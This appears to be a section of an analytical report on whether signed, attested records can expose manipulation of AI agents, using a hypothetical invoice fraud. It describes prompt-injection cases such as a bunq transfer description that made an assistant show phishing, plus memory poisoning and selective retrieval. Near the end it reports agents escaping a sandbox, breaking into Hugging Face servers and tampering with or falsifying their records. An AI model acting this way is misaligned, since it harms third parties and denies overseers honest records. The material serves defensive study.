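Suppose the hashes in the invoice case match, the directory's signature is valid, the log has no gaps, and a proof shows that the named model produced the payment order. Somebody may still have deceived the agent. These checks establish where a text came from and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but not whether it is true or whether its author meant to mislead. Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof of a guardrail as proof of safety, and the same warning applies to proof of inputs.

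Forough and colleagues list nine security goals for agents in protected hardware, including message authenticity, provenance and freshness. None of them concerns whether the content is honest, and they describe the list as intentionally narrower than agent safety as a whole.

Four kinds of manipulation can get past the checks, and they affect the five claims differently:

| Manipulation | Claims that can still hold | Claims that fail or stay open |
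|---|---|---|
| A genuine source carries hostile text | Integrity, origin, completeness, execution | Reliance |
| Someone selects which true documents the agent sees | Integrity, origin, completeness, execution | Reliance |
| Someone corrupts the agent's memory before the commitment | Integrity, completeness, execution | Origin, reliance |
| Content changes between hashing and use | Integrity, and origin of the hashed version | Completeness, execution, reliance |

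### Hostile text from a genuine source

Indirect prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Software can put markers around a document, but the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model likely to respect them.

Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, now considers the name a mistake. In a Hacker News discussion titled *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (2026), he wrote that after nearly four years of work, no one had found an equivalent fix for models.

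That discussion concerned a test at the Dutch bank bunq, which Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their company, Blue41, published the report on 29 April. The transfer was for €0.02, though some later accounts give the amount as €0.01 and date the case to June, when the report reached Hacker News.

The researchers put hostile text in the description of the transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and showed the recipient a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The assistant's guardrails missed the text because it resembled ordinary transaction data when read on its own.

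This was a controlled demonstration, and the assistant did not move any money. Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says it and bunq confirmed that the bank's countermeasures worked, but bunq does not appear to have published its own account. Widely used products have had more serious flaws. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

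A perfect record of the bunq conversation would have contained nothing false. The bank did receive the transfer, and the description did contain that text. If the bank had signed the record, the signature would have been valid.

However, the signature would have covered both the date and amount, which the bank records when it processes the transfer, and the description, which the sender writes. An overseer who sees one signature on the whole record could easily trust every field equally. It would help if the record named the author of each field, so that the agent's software could treat the description as text from a stranger. The purchasing agent has the same problem with the directory if suppliers write parts of their own entries.

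### How often injection succeeds

Published success rates from 2026 range from zero to about 80%, depending on the setting, the safeguards and the persistence of the attacker:

| Model or product | Setting | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
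| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | Commissioned test | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.00% |
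| Claude Code in Auto Mode | Independent researcher | Small number of targeted attempts | Roughly 60–80% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, where Anthropic publishes its safety tests. Digital Applied (2026) took the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 from a later system card. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the hostile text based on what has failed.

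The success rate against Opus 4.6 seems to have varied widely between scenarios, which a single percentage doesn't show. If every attempt in the graphical interface had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in each scenario. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that about a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200, while many others succumbed only after repeated attempts. The set of scenarios may also have been small, because 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14.

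The last two rows differ more sharply. Auto Mode replaces Claude Code's permission requests with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic recorded no successful attacks, and that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in most of his attempts.

Both results can be accurate. If the 720 runs were independent, the lack of any successes would mean the true success rate is probably below 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are close to repeats, and counting only the 72 separate scenarios rules out only rates above about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test, and Rehberger designed his attack for this product. His small sample shows that a determined expert can succeed, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary attackers do.

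Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Newer models may do better. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in September. The November card for version 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

All these tests concern one company's models, and none involves paying invoices. The manufacturer should ask for a test with its own tools and documents. It should also ask for the attack success rate after many attempts as well as after one, because a fraudster can keep sending emails.

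### True documents, chosen selectively

An agent can be misled without reading anything false. Suppose the manufacturer's files contain two genuine documents: an approval of the €18,400 invoice and a notice, written two days later, that withdraws the approval. The agent searches the files before it pays, but someone who controls the search tool makes it return only the approval, so the agent pays.

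The approval is authentic and unaltered, so the integrity and origin checks pass. The completeness check also passes, because it only tests whether the record includes everything that entered the context, and the withdrawal never entered it. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent had seen all the relevant documents.

The usual tests of reliance don't help either, because they measure the effect of removing inputs, and a document that was never in the context can't be removed. The auditor would have to know that the withdrawal exists, add it to the recorded context, run the model again, and see whether it still pays.

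Context can still be manipulated when the agent runs in a TEE. In the typical arrangement that Forough and colleagues describe, the retrieval software is inside the protected area, but the systems that store and search the documents are outside it or only partly covered. The attested program can accurately record what the search returned without detecting what it left out. A Merkle tree of the files would not fix this, because an inclusion proof shows that a document is in the collection, not that the search returned every relevant one.

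A better record would include the exact search query, a commitment to the whole collection as it stood that day, the version of the search software, and the ranked list of results. The auditor could then repeat the search. If the repeated search returned the withdrawal and the recorded one had not, the difference would need an explanation.

However, every search leaves something out, such as the eleventh match when a tool returns only the best ten, so an omission that the auditor can reproduce may be due to poor design rather than manipulation. When a document could cancel a payment, the agent's software would be safer fetching the invoice's current status directly than relying on a search to find it.

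### Memory that was false before anyone hashed it

A commitment to the agent's memory protects it only against later changes. If someone had already changed a stored note to include the stranger's account number, the software would load the false note, hash it and record it correctly. The record would be intact and complete, and the model would really have produced the payment order from that note. But the record would trace the note back only as far as the agent's memory, so it wouldn't show where the note came from.

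The first value in the hash chain that Rajagopalan and Rao use for memory commits to whatever the memory contains when the chain begins. If the software firm introduced the chain in June for an agent that had been running since January, the chain would protect five months of unchecked notes, including any false ones. The firm could start with an empty memory instead, or mark the older notes as unverified and bar the agent from taking payment details from them.

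Forough and colleagues use "memory" broadly to cover the current context, searchable document stores, records of past sessions, the model's parameters, and small add-on files produced by further training. An outsider can check a well-known open-weight model by comparing its hash with the published one. But only the software firm can state the correct hash for an add-on it trained itself, and if someone tampered with the training data, the corrupted add-on would match that hash and pass the check.

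### Content that changes after hashing

Context can change after it is checked but before the model uses it, which programmers call a gap between the time of check and the time of use. For example, a server might hash a request on arrival and then add a sentence to the system prompt. A gap can also open when a log identifies a document by its address. The agent's software might hash a supplier's web page on the first visit, then load the page again just before paying. If the page has changed and the software doesn't hash it again, the log contains a valid hash of text that the model did not use for the payment.

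The log has integrity, and the first version of the page did come from the supplier's site. But the log is incomplete because it omits a text that entered the context, and the claim of execution is false because the model produced the payment order from inputs other than those recorded. Re-running the model on the recorded context might reveal the discrepancy, as it might reveal a hidden instruction.

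Better engineering can help more with this gap than with the other manipulations. The software should copy each input once, hash that copy, and give the same copy to the model, with the hashing as close to the model as possible. The auditor can confirm this from the attested code. Even then, the text may still have to pass from the CPU to the GPU after it is hashed, and Forough and colleagues note that this path can cross a trust boundary even when the model runs in protected hardware.

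Rajagopalan and Rao use sequence numbers to prevent a related problem, the reuse of old requests. Every change to the agent's stored state raises a counter, and each tool request includes the counter's value. If the state has changed since the agent made the request, the values differ and the system rejects the request. This check does not compare the text that the system hashed with the text that the model received.

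### What context policies can rule out

Sealing the path that carries context to an agent stops outsiders from changing the data on the way, but the hostile text in the bunq attack was in the transfer before it reached the path. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, is therefore wrong to claim that the attack would be "impossible" in an attested payment system because the path is "attested and sealed". In an appendix, the speaker acknowledges that an attacker can still use prompt injection on an attested agent, and recommends adding deterministic policies to limit what the agent can do.

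Rajagopalan and Rao offer such policies and state their claim carefully enough to test. They argue that breaking their defences would take an attack on the cryptography, not clever rephrasing. In their system, every instruction, which they call a prompt, has a policy with a list $A$ of allowed resources, a list $D$ of denied resources and a set $C$ of constraints, such as read-only access. An agent acting on the prompt may perform operation $o$ on resource $r$ only if the pair belongs to

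$$\pi = \{(r, o) : r \in A,\; r \notin D,\; o \text{ satisfies } C\}.$$

When the agent turns the user's prompt into narrower ones, each new prompt inherits the policy and can only tighten it. A new prompt can shorten the allowed list or lengthen the denied list, and the stricter constraint applies. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions never expand along such a chain and that a denied resource stays denied. If the manufacturer's policy denies access to passwords and every tool call goes through the check, an attacker cannot use a hostile email to obtain them through the agent's tools, even if the model follows the email's instructions.

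Now suppose the policy for the purchasing agent allows directory lookups and payments of up to €20,000, and denies access to passwords. A hostile email persuades the agent to pay €18,400 to the stranger. The system would perform these checks:

- **Signature:** The agent's own key signs the prompts that it derives, so a prompt written by a deceived agent has a valid signature.
- **Ancestry:** The prompt descends from the manufacturer's instruction to pay approved invoices.
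- **State:** The hash chain is unbroken and the sequence number is current.
- **Required steps:** The policy can demand proof that a directory lookup took place, and it did.
- **Permission:** Payments are on the allowed list, and the amount is below the limit.

The payment passes because the policy deterministically limits which resources the agent may use and how, but has no rule about which account belongs to the supplier. The manufacturer could require the account number to match the one returned by the directory. Enforcing that rule would take something like the information-flow tracking in CaMeL, and the rule still wouldn't help if the directory were wrong.

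The bunq demonstration would be even harder to block with lists of resources, because the assistant read the customer's transactions and replied to the customer, as the bank built it to do. A rule against unapproved links in replies, one option Vissers and Van hamme discussed with bunq, could have stopped that particular message.

Rajagopalan and Rao also propose a check on meaning. Each derived prompt carries the user's original request, so a second model can score how far the agent has drifted from it. But that score is a model's judgment, and they argue that a probabilistic model can't be made to behave deterministically. The score might also miss the false payment, since paying a supplier's invoice is what the manufacturer asked for. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying an agent's intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. The claim of deterministic prevention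 therefore holds for actions outside the agent's permissions but not for harmful ones within them.

### What investigators gain from the records

Attested records are useful even if they don't prevent deception. After the €18,400 is gone, the manufacturer needs the exact text the agent read to work out what misled the agent, who is responsible and how to stop it from happening again.

Finding the hostile input is easiest when the record keeps the text itself. In a case like bunq's, the record would include the transfer description, and the bank's data would identify the account that sent it. Another version of Blue41's report, which does not name the bank, says security teams need to see what an assistant retrieved, what it produced and which tools it used. A compromised assistant often behaves differently, for example by adding outside links or leaving out information it would normally show.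 Comparing its record with those of ordinary conversations can lead an investigator to the input that caused the change.

If the record contained a separate hash of each description, the bank could also search for other customers whose assistants had read the same text, without opening their conversations. The search would find only exact copies, so an attacker could evade it by changing a single character in each one.

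Some hostile inputs are hard to recognise even when read in full. According to Heaton, the content in Rehberger's test did not tell the model to do anything harmful. An investigator who searched the record only for suspicious commands would have found none.

An auditor can re-run the model with and without the suspect email to test whether it influenced the agent, but one or two runs are not enough. If an injection works 17.8% of the time, as single attempts did against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, ten runs with the email would all be harmless about 14% of the time. The auditor would need 16 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

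The records also help assign responsibility, because different people control different weak points. A hostile email points to its sender, one-sided search results to whoever runs the search tool, and a false note to whoever could write to the agent's memory. A mismatch between the hashed text and the text the agent used points to the operator or its software.

They can also protect the manufacturer from a false excuse. A software firm whose employee had redirected the payment might blame prompt injection and produce a hostile email as proof. If the firm had given an auditor a commitment to the full context on the day of the payment, it could not add the email six weeks later. But the firm could have sent the email to its own agent beforehand, so the manufacturer would still need evidence of where the email came from.

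A record of inputs can help prevent a second fraudulent payment by showing which source to exclude, although it can't stop the first. Rajagopalan and Rao object that, without enforcement, an attack succeeds before anyone detects it. Removing the field that carried the text is more effective than blocking the sender, which may achieve little because an attacker can use another address or bank account. Commenters on tvissers's Hacker News post suggested that ordinary software could show transfer descriptions to the customer without passing them through the model. The assistant could then no longer answer questions about what a payment was for, but the purchasing agent would lose very little if its software removed account numbers from emails before the model read them.

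## Who requires such records, and who may read them?

Investigators can use a record only if the operator kept it and they have a right to read it. EU law will soon require logs from some AI systems, and industry rules already call for them. Most of these rules leave the log with the operator.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the manufacturer would need a contract that entitles it to the records.

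Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page says that the logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and must support monitoring after it goes into use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
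- **Article 26** requires the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor how it operates. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, notes that deployers must also keep logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

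Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs, but it does not mention signatures, hashes or outside witnesses, and its general duty does not say that a log must include prompts. It specifies the contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. In their draft format for agent transcripts, Birkholz and colleagues cite the clause on matching inputs as a requirement to record prompts, but the clause would not cover a purchasing agent. Their list of explicit rules against tampering contains nothing from the AI Act. A text file that the software firm could edit might be enough to satisfy the wording of Article 12.

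*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full technical log would not be enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak human oversight. By that argument, operators would also have to record how people worked with the system, which would put more personal data in the logs.

### Industry standards and US rules

The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and issued a European Standard with the same title that December. As Birkholz and colleagues quote the specification, operators must log system and user actions to support investigations, and should analyse the logs for anomalies. The specification also calls for an audit log of changes to system prompts. In the invoice case, such a log could show that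 the software firm had rewritten the agent's instructions between two payments, if the firm had kept the log honestly.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment-card industry, advises that logs should, "where possible", be sufficient to audit the prompts and reasoning behind an output. It also wants a named human to be responsible for what the AI does. The logged reasoning may be less useful than the council hopes, because models often leave out what influenced them. The industry's general security standard is stricter about storage. According to Birkholz and colleagues, it requires audit trails that nobody can alter, kept for twelve months with three months immediately available.

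In the United States, several existing rules on records could apply to agents in particular sectors. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, connects one receipt format to the EU's Article 12 and to US rules that include:

- record-keeping by securities brokers
- audit controls for health data
- New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies
- the AI laws of Colorado and Texas

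The format requires a hash of the data behind each action, a hash chain and a timestamp from an outside service. If the software signed a receipt without checking any policy, the receipt must be labelled "observation" instead of "allow", so that a firm cannot imply it approved an action it only watched. These requirements bind only those who adopt the format. The May draft is an individual submission to the IETF and expires on 2 December 2026.

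### What a record gives away

The text that makes a record useful is often confidential. The context behind the payment order includes the supplier's bank details, employees' names in the email, and the software firm's system prompt. Birkholz and colleagues warn that messages and tool outputs may contain personal data and that reasoning may contain confidential information. They recommend restricting access to logs and recording who reads them.

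An operator can share a record in several ways:

| Method | What the overseer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | Read the whole context and re-run the model on it | Every reader gets the personal data and the system prompt |
| Disclose selected parts | Check the disclosed parts against a commitment | The operator may withhold the part that matters |
| Encrypt to one reader | Read everything that was encrypted | A lost key makes the record unreadable, and a stolen key exposes it |
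| Share only hashes | Check whether a text produced later is the original | Somebody must keep the originals, and outsiders can guess short inputs |

For the disputed payment, selected parts might be enough to show which account number the directory returned. An auditor who wants to measure the agent's reliance on the email needs the full context, because the rest of the text affects how the model responds. The manufacturer could limit exposure by naming one auditor in the contract and having the firm encrypt the full record to that auditor's key, much as Sello encrypts receipts to the agent's owner.

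A hash alone does not hide a value if someone can try all the possibilities. Suppose a receipt contains the plain SHA-256 hash of the payment amount. There are 10 million possible amounts between €0.01 and €100,000. A computer that tried a million a second, a modest speed for this task, would find the €18,400 within ten seconds. Hashing a whole sentence would not help if the rest of the sentence were predictable.

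Adding a long, secret random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents a reader from testing guesses against the hash, but each part of the record needs its own salt. If the amount and the account number shared one, the firm would reveal that salt when it disclosed the amount, and the reader could then test guesses for the account number.

Salts also make records harder to compare, because the same text no longer gives the same hash. A bank could not use salted hashes to find every customer whose assistant had read the same hostile transfer description. If it also computed a keyed hash of each description, using the same secret key for all of them, it could match identical texts without letting outsiders test guesses at the text.

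The same tension exists in Gomes Marques's format, which uses a hash of each action to match records from different systems. A random salt would break the match unless the systems shared it, but without something unpredictable in the description of the action, an outsider could guess a routine payment from its hash. The receipts also include the size of the underlying data and may include a preview, both of which make guessing easier.

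### Keeping records and deleting them

The AI Act requires records to be kept for at least six months. For cloud services used by the US government, Birkholz and colleagues list twelve months in active storage and eighteen more in cold storage. They recommend keeping agent records in general for at least twelve months.

Keeping records for six months would cover the supplier's complaint, which came six weeks after the payment. It might not cover an error that entered the agent's memory earlier. If the agent read a forged email in March and used its note about that email in late September, a firm that kept records only for the minimum period could already have deleted the March record.

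Longer retention conflicts with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions including data that the law requires an organisation to keep and data needed for legal claims. A firm whose purchasing agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category would have no retention duty under that Act, so it would need another reason to refuse an erasure request, such as the dispute itself.

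An append-only log makes deletion harder, because its keeper cannot remove an entry unnoticed. The firm should therefore put only salted hashes in the log and keep the text and salts in ordinary storage. If the firm later destroys the text and its salt, the hash chain still verifies, and nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash. A regulator might still treat that hash as personal data if somebody else had a copy of the salt.

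Encrypting the text and later destroying the key has a similar effect, but it is riskier when the encrypted text is in a public log, because anyone can copy the log and wait for the encryption to fail or the key to leak.

Deletion also destroys evidence, because after the firm erases the email, the log can show that an entry existed but not what it contained. Gomes Marques's format forbids discarding the data behind a receipt during its retention period. A company that adopts the format could therefore receive a valid erasure request that it cannot meet without breaking the format's rules. The company could reduce this problem by keeping names and bank details out of the agent's context when the task doesn't need them.

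### Who pays and who gains

The manufacturer would gain most from a reliable record of the payment, but the software firm would bear most of the drawbacks. Running the agent in a TEE needs a larger server and slows the agent somewhat. The legal risk may matter more to the firm. If its own employee swapped the account number, a record that the firm can't alter could prove it, whereas with an ordinary log the firm can blame the directory.

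An honest firm has more to gain, since the same record could clear it of blame. It might offer signed records to win customers, but only if customers value them before anything has gone wrong. The PCI council's named individual would also have a personal interest in good evidence.

The directory's owner has less reason to take part. It would have to manage keys and create proof of its own mistakes by signing every answer, and the benefit would go to companies that may not be its customers. A large buyer, such as a government or major bank, could require signed answers in its contracts, but a single manufacturer probably could not.

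Companies that sell the technology have the clearest incentive to call for such records. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of TRACE (2026), an Intel executive says the industry "must move to cryptographically-verifiable AI", and an AMD executive calls confidential computing "essential infrastructure". Both companies sell processors with TEEs, and OPAQUE sells confidential computing. They may be right, but Intel and AMD also decline responsibility for physical attacks, which matter most when the operator owns the server. A regulator seeking evidence against such an operator should not rely on a TRACE record alone.

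### The Hugging Face incident

OPAQUE's main example is from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Poireault quotes OPAQUE's argument that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

The companies' own accounts support only part of this argument. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events but says the company did not know which model was responsible for them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline. For that timeline, Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used and matched them with its own logs.

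OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Ordinary records held by separate organisations were enough to make the link. A TRACE record could have identified the model sooner only if OpenAI had shared it, but OpenAI did not know until that day that its agents were involved.

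OpenAI also had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders of the July response did not recognize the significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Signatures on the alerts would not have changed how staff interpreted them. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

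OPAQUE is right that the sandbox settings did not show what the agents did. But the agents escaped through unknown flaws in a service the sandbox allowed them to use, so an attestation made when the sandbox started could have confirmed the approved settings and still missed the escape.

The incident gives better support for keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach. OpenAI reports that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If an agent falsifies a transcript before the hardware signs it, the signature will still be valid.

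Their investigation also shows how outsiders can read confidential records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could redact anything not already public, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

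OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators reported gaps, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The investigators depended on the company they were investigating to choose and supply the records. If OpenAI had deposited a numbered commitment to each run with an outside party as the run happened, the investigators could have checked whether any committed transcript was missing or altered, without OpenAI having to publish any transcripts.
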